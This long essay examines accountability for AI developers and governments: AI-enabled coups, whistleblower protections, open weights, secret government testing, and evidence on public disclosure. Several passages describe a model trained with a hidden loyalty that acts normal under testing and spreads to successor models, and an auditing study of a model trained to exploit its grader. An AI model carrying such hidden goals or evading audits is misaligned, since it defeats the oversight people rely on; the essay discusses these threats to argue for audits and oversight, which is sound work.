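*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines one of the worst possibilities, that AI could help someone seize a country. Seizing a country has always required many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the offices running, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do this work, the makers of these systems may no longer need people who could refuse.

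One danger is that a few people get exclusive use of the most powerful systems, or openly command a workforce of AIs that obeys only them. Another is a secret loyalty, where a model seems to serve its users or its institution while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. A chief executive might get a few trusted engineers to train this into a model. The model would behave normally under testing and act on its loyalty only when it had a good chance of success. If it then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on without more human conspirators, and the armed forces might eventually buy one of those successors.

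Concentration makes it easier to give an AI system a hidden loyalty, spread it and keep it from being found. A small team has fewer people who might object. A government that buys all its AI from one developer would put the same hidden loyalty into every department. And outsiders without a comparable model have no trustworthy AI to help them inspect the system.

*AI-Enabled Coups* analyzes what could happen and offers no case of a developer doing this. An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) provides some evidence on whether outsiders would notice. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as is the case for most outsiders, and it failed. The evidence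 is limited because only one team failed, and because the hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the system that graded the model, which is very different from plotting a coup.

Davidson and his co-authors therefore want audits that look specifically for secret loyalties, and they want several independent parties to have access to the strongest capabilities. Both measures require the developer to give up some control, which a conspirator would be the least likely to do voluntarily.

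### Insiders who speak up

Employees avoid most of these difficulties because they have the skill to judge what the company is doing and can see it without asking for access. But they rely on the company for their income, and it can stop paying them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives whistleblowers the most specific protection. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for reporting, or use contracts to stop them from reporting, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest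 developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and report to directors every quarter.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds, including a model evading its developer's control. An employee who found a secret loyalty might struggle to show that it meets this definition, because a model that obeys the chief executive is arguably under its developer's control. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate,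 but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

Other places rely on broader laws. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 had no whistleblower section, so staff had only the state's general labour law to protect them. The European Union's AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

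OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, made public in October 2026, shows how much these details could matter. Tomek Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to his post, reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting it in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Mikita Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with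 outsiders could be next.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It added that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and that many of its researchers already worked with such organisations.

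Outsiders can't tell who is right. The two accounts don't fully conflict, because a researcher could be doing his job by talking to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbade. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports the letter's claim that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, but OpenAI has chosen not to publish its investigation file. Companies have decent reasons to keep personnel matters private, but an independent reviewer could read the file in confidence and say whether it supports the dismissals. Without one, the public has only the word of two interested parties.

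Whoever is right, a colleague at OpenAI who wants to tell METR about a problem now knows that doing so can end with a security guard taking her badge, and she doesn't know which disclosures are allowed. SB 53 might not help her, because METR is neither a government authority nor her boss.

Employees are much safer speaking in a large group than alone. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement is useful testimony from people who know the technology, but it is little evidence of how a company treats dissent, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as the blogger thezvi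 recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

### Whether a few builders are easier to watch

Concentration makes AI developers easier to inspect because there are few of them. A regulator could post a team at each of a dozen companies, but not at each of 5,000. Bank supervisors already post teams at the largest American banks.

Large builders are also hard to hide. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough electricity for about 1.5 million American homes. An inspector who knows where the big data centres are has a fair idea of where frontier training can happen. If the same capability were spread over thousands of small operators, she would struggle to find them all.

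This argument supports having an inspector, but it does little to show that concentration is harmless without one. No frontier developer has a resident examiner like those who make large banks easy to watch. Having few builders also removes some informal checks. Staff have fewer places to go if they quit, customers have fewer alternatives, and investigators have fewer companies to compare when judging whether a practice is normal. The science-fiction writer David Brin relies on this kind of competition when he proposes that rival AIs watch each other.

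A government overseeing only five developers could set up serious oversight at fairly low cost, but those companies would also have the money and importance to resist it. Whether concentration helps or hurts accountability depends mostly on whether the government establishes oversight before the companies become powerful enough to resist it. So far, the companies have grown much faster than the oversight.

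### The quarrel over open weights

If too few people hold powerful models, one remedy is to release the models' weights openly. This idea split the industry in July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. By early August, 235 companies had signed it (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed late, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

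The letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. It says open weights let many researchers look for flaws, let customers escape dependence on one supplier, and equip defenders against attackers who already use advanced AI. The letter concedes that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Four days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a related argument that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments.

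Amodei, replying for Anthropic, has the opposite fear, that dangerous abilities will spread beyond anyone's control. He denies wanting a ban, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But nobody can withdraw weights after release, and monitoring their use or keeping safeguards on them is very difficult. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he says, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to roll out even in the best case. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

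Each position suits the business of the companies that hold it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps closed. But OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models, and they signed the letter, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain the positions.

The letter is right that open weights break the developer's monopoly on evidence, but only for the models that companies choose to release. A law that protected open weights would still let a developer keep its best model for its own staff. Open weights also make it harder to find someone to hold accountable. If a stranger downloads a model, trains away its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the original developer can say that it no longer controls the model, and the police may never find the stranger.

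The two sides are closer on testing than their rhetoric suggests, since the letter also calls for rigorous evaluation. Amodei hopes that tests before release can show whether an open model is too dangerous. Tests can show what a model can do for an attacker, but they are much less likely to resolve the two sides' disagreement over whether defenders with the same model would act before attackers do.

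## When governments build, test or use AI in secret

Amodei and the open-weights letter both call for AI models to be tested before release, and a government is an obvious candidate to do it. But a government can also build models, and buy them for its soldiers and spies. It may then have a conflict of interest, because it would have to judge a system that it paid for and depends on.

A state can also make silence a legal duty and imprison people who break it. A private developer relies on contracts, and the worst it can do to staff who talk is dismiss or sue them.

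### How a state keeps its secrets

The most basic tool is classification, in which officials mark information as secret and let only people with clearance read it. This removes the first part of accountability, in which the actor explains what it did. US agencies reported over 23 million classification decisions in the 2008 fiscal year (Pozen, 2010, *Deep Secrecy*). *Security Classification of Information* describes how officials usually defend a secret by saying that anyone who knew what they know would agree with them. Nobody without clearance can check that claim.

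Exemptions from freedom-of-information law stop the forum from asking questions. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold some of them, for instance to protect national security or a company's trade secrets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), an agency can even refuse to say whether a record exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. A journalist who asked an intelligence agency for its tests of a new AI model might not find out whether it had done any. She could go to court, where judges can review the decision afresh, but they rarely overrule the government on classified material, according to Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007).

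The third tool is the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. This prevents judgement and consequences, because a court can't rule on evidence that has been excluded. Suppose the agent that deleted the supplier's customer records had been working for a defence agency. The supplier might identify the agency, sue, and still lose because the logs were secret.

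### Thompson's dilemma

Some policies that citizens want will work only if the government keeps them secret. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, for example. But citizens can't approve a policy they have never heard of. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as a conflict within democracy, since voters want officials to answer for their policies and also want those policies to work. He wrote that sometimes "the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009).

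Thompson argued that the decision to keep a secret should itself be public. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) quotes his phrase for this, "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Citizens can debate whether the police may carry out surprise raids without knowing when the next one is. In a 1996 book with Amy Gutmann, he had turned this idea into a test. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details afterwards. A government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval for having them, but it wouldn't have to say where they were.

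Sagar objects that the executive decides how much harm a disclosure would do. It can therefore decide that even explaining why it needs a secret would be too harmful, or give reasons too general to be useful. For decades the US government refused to publish even the total intelligence budget. William Colby, a former head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Congress that publishing a single figure would lead people to ask what it included and why it had changed, and that officials would soon be describing their activities in detail.

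This objection is strong if the executive chooses what to publish, but much weaker if the legislature does. In 2007 Congress required the government to publish the total intelligence budget. The government has done so every year since, and its intelligence agencies continue to operate.

### Shallow and deep secrets

Pozen also borrows the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work but doesn't know what was said, the discussion is a shallow secret. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, it is a deep one.

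Most government secrets fall somewhere in between. Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would hardly increase the number who know, but it might stop the plot, because their job is to enforce the law.

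Deep secrets do more damage to accountability because nobody knows to ask about them. Anyone filing a freedom-of-information request has to describe the records they want, and a person who doesn't know she has been wronged won't sue. The CIA had been holding prisoners at secret sites abroad for perhaps four years before the *Washington Post* revealed the sites in 2005. An AI example might be an agency using an unannounced model to choose which citizens to watch.

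### *United States v. Reynolds*

In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilians sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report contained military secrets and refused to show it even to the trial judge. The judge ruled for the widows and an appeals court agreed. But the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which formally established the state secrets privilege.

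According to ABA Journal, Chief Justice Fred Vinson saw a "reasonable danger" that the report would mention the secret equipment. The justices accepted this without reading the report. The widows then settled for a total of $170,000.

The Air Force declassified the report in 1996. The secret project had nothing to do with the crash, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The base commander, the mechanics and the crew had all made mistakes.

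The families went back to court and accused the Air Force of lying. In a petition quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004), they said the report contained nothing close to a military secret. The government denied any fraud, and the courts refused to reopen the case. The Air Force may not have lied, since an official at the time could have believed that any document about the flight was sensitive. Either way, the widows lost their best evidence of negligence, and it stayed hidden for more than 40 years.

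The secret in *Reynolds* was shallow, because the widows knew that a report existed, what it was about and who had it. The court also announced its rule in a published opinion, so anyone could read why the government was allowed to withhold evidence. This openness is much of what Thompson asks for in advance, but the review that should have followed came decades too late.

The case shows a weakness in both ideas. People who know about a secret can challenge it, but the challenge achieves little unless someone independent reads what the government is hiding. Condon, a law professor, similarly argues that shallow secrets can still hide illegal conduct.

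*Reynolds* was still the government's main authority in a state secrets case before the Supreme Court in 2021, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2021). The campaign site Privacy SOS describes another case, in which an FBI agent's clerical error put Rahinah Ibrahim on a no-fly list. The government invoked state secrets in her lawsuit, though according to the site the files held only an embarrassing mistake.

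### The unpublished American tests

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements let staff from other agencies take part and allow testing in classified settings.

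CAISI also used to publish assessments. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times). The order asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI and other companies argued for keeping CAISI's role. By July, technology companies and policy groups were complaining that they couldn't tell what the government was doing, and civilian and intelligence agencies seemed to be coordinating poorly, according to *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026).

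On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework for the new tests. It didn't disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and that neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or even say whether a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so.

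Everyone knows the framework exists, so it is a shallow secret, but a particular review could be a deep one. If testers found that a submitted model could hack into power stations, and the developer released it anyway, the public might never learn that there had been a review.

The arrangement also fails much of Thompson's test. The decision to test models is public, but the government is hiding more than details. It could keep the test questions secret and still publish which dangers it looks for, what result would worry it and how it would respond. Without that information, citizens can't judge whether the policy is any good. The framework isn't a forum in Bovens's sense either, because companies take part voluntarily, as they do under the self-regulation pact agreed at the White House in September.

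### The case for secret testing

There are reasonable security grounds for secret testing. A Semafor columnist thinks the framework is really meant to give the government a head start on what new models can do. If a model finds a way into a widely used operating system, officials will want time to repair their own computers, and perhaps to use the flaw against an adversary, before anyone else hears about it. Publishing the result could also tell criminals where to look.

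Secrecy also makes the tests harder to cheat, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, deliberately or by accident. A company might be more willing to supply a version without safeguards if it trusted the testers to keep quiet. *Not So Exceptional* (Colaresi 2014) notes that even famous advocates of openness, including Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham, allowed exceptions for national security.

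These are good reasons to hide test questions and newly discovered flaws, but much weaker reasons to hide the whole framework. Semafor's columnist concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, but argues that the science of AI testing is so young that the government has little to hide yet. If so, publishing the framework would do little harm, and outside researchers could help improve it. CAISI's record is further evidence that a government can publish some results and keep others confidential.

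The head start also creates a conflict of interest. An agency that wants to break into foreign computers has a reason to welcome an ability that a safety tester should worry about. It might prefer that the developer leave the ability in place and keep it secret. If the same officials run the tests and use the results for hacking, outsiders cannot tell which purpose took priority.

Secrecy can leave officials poorly informed. Kwon (2025) argues in *Democracy in the Dark* that policymakers who default to secrecy because they fear an arms race may not be able to see where advanced systems are in use. The complaints about coordination make this more plausible, because civilian testers can't use an intelligence agency's findings if they don't receive them.

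### China's published tests

China is more open about one part of its testing. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. A technical document from 2024 describes the tests, which must include at least 2,000 questions covering the risks on a published list. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

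These requirements are public, but they mostly concern the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The list of risks begins with political content, such as calls to overthrow the state. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results, so outsiders have little evidence of how strictly it applies the standard.

The 2023 measures also do not cover internal deployment, because they exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. They give the public no information about military use. Chinese companies have to answer to the regulator, but China has no independent court or opposition party that could hold the regulator to account for its own decisions.

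### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government is in a dispute with Anthropic over how it may use the company's AI models. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to the company's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

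In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It ordered its own offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The law at issue covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that a company enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith did not fit that description. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

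On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law behind it covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so it wouldn't perform national security work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

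The two rulings rest on laws that define a supply chain risk differently, so they conflict mainly over retaliation. The California judge thought the government had punished Anthropic for its views, but the Washington majority rejected that claim. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

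The Pentagon has a fair democratic argument. Voters choose the government, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do. A military that relies on a model also needs to know that the supplier won't disable the model in a crisis.

"All lawful uses" protects citizens only if they can find out what the government considers lawful. Pozen describes how the George W. Bush administration relied on secret legal opinions to justify harsh interrogations and warrantless surveillance. The public learned about the interrogation opinion from a leak almost two years after officials wrote it. If a similar opinion allowed an AI system to sift Americans' messages, the government would consider the use lawful and almost nobody else would know about it. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a public rule, though in this case it brought the question into open court.

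The dispute could also make developers less frank. The government asks Anthropic to submit its unreleased models for voluntary tests, but bars government contractors from using Anthropic's models. A company in that position might reasonably wonder what else officials will do with the test results.

### Intelligence committees

In most democracies, legislators as well as the public oversee the intelligence agencies. A committee of legislators can hear secrets, question officials and cut budgets. Such a committee could be a forum in Bovens's sense, even though it meets in private.

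Pozen thinks Congress is well suited to this work because its members answer to voters and come from different parties and places. He worries much less about a secret known to a varied group of officials and legislators than about one known to a few like-minded people, even if the public is equally ignorant of both. US law already requires the president to tell at least eight congressional leaders about covert operations.

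In practice a committee often knows only what the executive tells it. Most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned about President Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the news. Sagar quotes Senator Ron Wyden: "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Senators usually get a briefing instead of examining the records themselves, as a bank examiner can do with loan files.

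Party loyalty is another problem for secret committees. Members who disagree with the majority can't take their concerns to the press, as they could on an ordinary committee, so a majority from the president's party can bury a scandal. Sagar also warns that a hostile majority might reveal secrets to embarrass the president. Citizens can't see a secret committee's work, so they can't tell whether it is diligent or captured. Giving legislators more access doesn't fully solve this. Some European legislatures see more secret information than Congress does, yet a 2006 Council of Europe report found that several member states had colluded in secret American transfers of prisoners.

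AI would make the committees' work even harder. Legislators can understand a plan to bug an embassy, but few could judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound. A committee would need engineers with security clearance and direct access to the test results. Agencies would also have to tell the committee about new systems without being asked.

Pozen suggests making officials disclose the kinds of things they do, their reasons and the legal authority they rely on, while specific targets and methods stay secret. For AI, Congress could require agencies to publish each year how many models they had tested, which dangers they had looked for and how many releases they had asked companies to delay. Agencies would also have to publish their legal grounds for using AI on citizens. The committees would get the detailed results. An official could still leave something out, but that would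 break the law, and a colleague who noticed could report a specific violation.

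## The case for sunshine and the evidence on public disclosure

A government agency that published its legal grounds for using AI on citizens would do little good unless somebody read them and had a way to object. The sunshine view is that public scrutiny is the main way to keep the conduct of powerful actors acceptable. It is more than a century old, so there is a fair amount of evidence on when it is right, though nearly all of it comes from outside AI.

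### Brandeis and the bankers' fees

Louis Brandeis (1913) wrote in *Other People's Money* that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants." Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later became a Supreme Court justice, was criticizing a small group of investment bankers. The syndicate that promoted the Steel Trust took securities worth $62.5 million for a few weeks' work, and J. P. Morgan & Co. got $12.5 million of that just for managing the syndicate. Investors ultimately paid for this, and Brandeis thought they put up with it partly because they didn't know how much the bankers took.

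Brandeis proposed that any banker selling a stock or bond should have to state his commission in every circular and advertisement, and name everyone who shared in it. The law wouldn't cap the commission or stop anyone from making a bad bargain. Investors who saw an excessive fee would refuse to buy, and fees would come down. To explain why he wanted the names, Brandeis described a banker who told him that his firm had given $10,000 of stock to the president of another bank so that the president wouldn't shrug if a customer asked about it.

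Brandeis is famous for his line about sunlight, but he also set a less well-known condition, that the facts must be disclosed directly to investors. He thought that merely filing them with a government office would be almost useless, like a food law that let manufacturers deposit their ingredients with a department instead of printing them on the label. Britain had tried a similar rule for company promoters. Brandeis blamed its failure partly on promoters filing their statements only with an official, and partly on a clause that let investors waive the requirement.

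Brandeis had little evidence that informed investors would act. In the spring of 1913, syndicates offered nine issues worth about $136 million in London, and the public bought only about a tenth. He relied on the *Daily Mail*, which reported that investors resented the underwriters' cut. But money was tight at the time, as he admitted, and the newspaper was guessing at investors' motives.

### Brin and the danger of secret AI

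Brandeis wanted investors to see what bankers were doing. David Brin, the science-fiction writer who wants rival AIs to watch each other, argues more broadly for what he calls reciprocal accountability, in which citizens, companies and governments all know enough about one another to catch wrongdoing.

Bruce Schneier, the security expert, objected in 2008 that information is worth more to people who already have power. If a police force and a citizen can each watch the other, the police gain more. Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that powerful people gain even more from secrets. He thinks free societies have dealt with this by setting elites against each other, such as regulators against business magnates, and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations. This is a decent reply, but it depends on rivals strong and skilled enough to use what they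 see, and there are few of those in frontier AI.

In another essay, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin surveys half a dozen routes to advanced AI and suggests that efforts made in secret may be the most worrying. His example is high-frequency trading programs. Wall Street firms design them to take money from other traders, and do so without the criticism and peer review that would catch mistakes in ordinary science. He proposes having more AIs, independent of each other and roughly equal, with good reasons to report on one another.

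Brin admits that this would be difficult to set up. He argues mainly from history, saying that moral preaching failed for thousands of years to restrain kings and priests, while competition in markets, courts, science and elections has partly succeeded. This is a good reason to distrust a single secret project, but weaker support for the idea that AIs will police each other, because models from a few companies with similar methods might share the same faults, or cooperation might be easier for them than competition.

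### Openness about purpose and means

Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist at the University of Wisconsin, has wanted the public to control AI since his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, as he recalls in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. In 2016 he joined the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the roboticist David Hanson and two others in a petition for openness about what AI is for and how it works. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, gives separate reasons for each demand. Programmers everywhere could look for flaws in a system if they could see how it works, as they do with the open-source operating system Linux. If people knew what a system was for, they could notice that a friendly chatbot was steering them towards a product or a candidate, and they could press for treaties on military uses.

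A year later Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI from a conference in California. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) complained that only two of the 23 call for transparency, one about why an AI system caused harm and the other about judicial decisions. He thought this required too much trust in the people building AI, and cited Volkswagen, a respectable company that had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in trade-secret software.

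*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) addresses a common objection to open-source AI, that it would show malicious people how to build something dangerous. A year later, Hibbard also addressed another common objection, that openness would sacrifice a competitive advantage. He answered that the stakes for humanity outweigh that advantage, but he didn't explain why a company or country afraid of losing would agree.

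Both Brin and the petition praised OpenAI, then new and committed to openness, as a step in the right direction. OpenAI now sells access to closed models. A developer can give up voluntary openness when it becomes expensive, which is a good reason to want rules.

### Four measures for AI developers

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), from the Foundation for American Innovation, presents the most developed version of the sunshine view for frontier AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who gave up his OpenAI equity so that he could criticise the company, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published it in October 2024. They had taken different sides on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed the month before.

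Kokotajlo and Ball start from the premise that nobody knows whether AI will matter about as much as word processing or will exceed human abilities altogether. AI companies say that democracies should decide AI policy, but voters and legislators can't decide sensibly if they have no idea what the companies are building. Legislators might pass a harmful law, or do nothing when they should act. Kokotajlo and Ball also fear that only the companies and a few senior officials would know about a system that could change the world.

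Their first measure would require a developer to tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. The developer would disclose that the model has the capability but not how the company achieved it. Second, developers should publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users can tell a fault from an intended behaviour. Third, they should publish their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe, after removing sensitive passages. The last measure is legal protection for whistleblowers, modelled on the final version of SB 1047.

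This proposal is much less demanding than Hibbard's because it largely leaves out the "means". That makes it less burdensome for companies and easier to agree on, but it has weaknesses. Kokotajlo and Ball would allow a government institute to announce a new capability without naming the developer, so the public would know about the capability but not whom to question. A regulator would also not have to approve the safety cases, so a developer could publish a poor one, read the criticism, and go ahead.

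Some companies fell short of even weaker promises the following year. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety testing.

### From publication to better conduct

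The proposals for disclosure differ in what they would publish, but they depend on much the same argument. To show that disclosure will improve an organisation's conduct, its supporters need all of these premises:

1. The published information is true, and relevant to the conduct that matters.
2. Somebody outside the organisation can understand it.
3. Those people can do something about it.
4. The organisation cares what they do, and behaves better as a result.
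5. The gains exceed the costs.

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe the same process as an "action cycle" with six steps. A city might require restaurants by law to display a hygiene grade in the window. A diner notices a C and eats somewhere else. The owner sees that takings have fallen, works out why, and cleans the kitchen. The cycle can break at any step. The diner may not care about hygiene, or there may be no other restaurant nearby. The owner may blame the fall in takings on the weather.

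People are busy and mostly follow habits, so Fung and colleagues think information works only if it fits into decisions that people already make. People have to find it useful, understand it, and receive it at the right time and place. Organisations have habits too. A car company that takes three or four years to design a car can't respond quickly when buyers turn away from models that roll over.

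Fung and colleagues also distinguish between a rule that changes behaviour and one that achieves its purpose. The United States introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer. If shoppers use the labels to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without serving that purpose.

They reviewed eight American disclosure rules and rated how well each had worked by 2004.

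| What organisations had to disclose | Rating by Fung and colleagues | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | High | Investors already used such figures, and managers watch the share price |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | High | Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat |
| Mortgage lending by race, income and area | High | Community groups and bank regulators used the figures to put pressure on banks |
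| Nutrients in packaged food | Moderate | Many shoppers didn't understand the labels or cared more about price and taste |
| Toxic releases from factories | Moderate | Regulators used the figures, but home buyers mostly didn't |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderate | Workers found the safety sheets confusing, but some employers switched chemicals |
| Hospital safety records | Ineffective | Few patients knew about the report cards or had much choice of hospital |
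| Plans to close a factory | Ineffective | Sixty days' notice was too late to change the decision |

This mixed record may overstate how well disclosure works, since the team chose mature rules with strong legal backing. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the analysis to eighteen policies in the US and elsewhere, and found that disclosure policies are often ineffective or counterproductive.

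Disclosure can change conduct for the worse. Some surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania seem to have responded to published report cards by operating on healthier patients, which improves their numbers even if their surgery is no better. Enron and WorldCom, which had to publish their earnings every quarter, manipulated those figures because investors were obsessed with them.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

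For years the best evidence for public disclosure came from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within a month the county passed a law on hygiene grades, and in January 1998 inspectors began issuing cards marked A, B or C. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the cards immediately, while others at first let owners choose.

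In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with confidential tax records showing the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%.

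Higher scores could simply mean that inspectors had become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors don't control. They compared admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and used other digestive disorders as a second comparison, since clean kitchens shouldn't affect ulcers. If F is the average logarithm of admissions for food-related illness, D is the same for other digestive disorders, and Δ means the change after grading began, the basic idea is:

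effect of grading = (ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF elsewhere) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD elsewhere)

Researchers found that food-related hospital admissions fell by about 20% after restaurants began posting letter grades for hygiene in their windows. If the grades caused this fall, disclosure looked like a very cheap way to protect people. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the illness result came up in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

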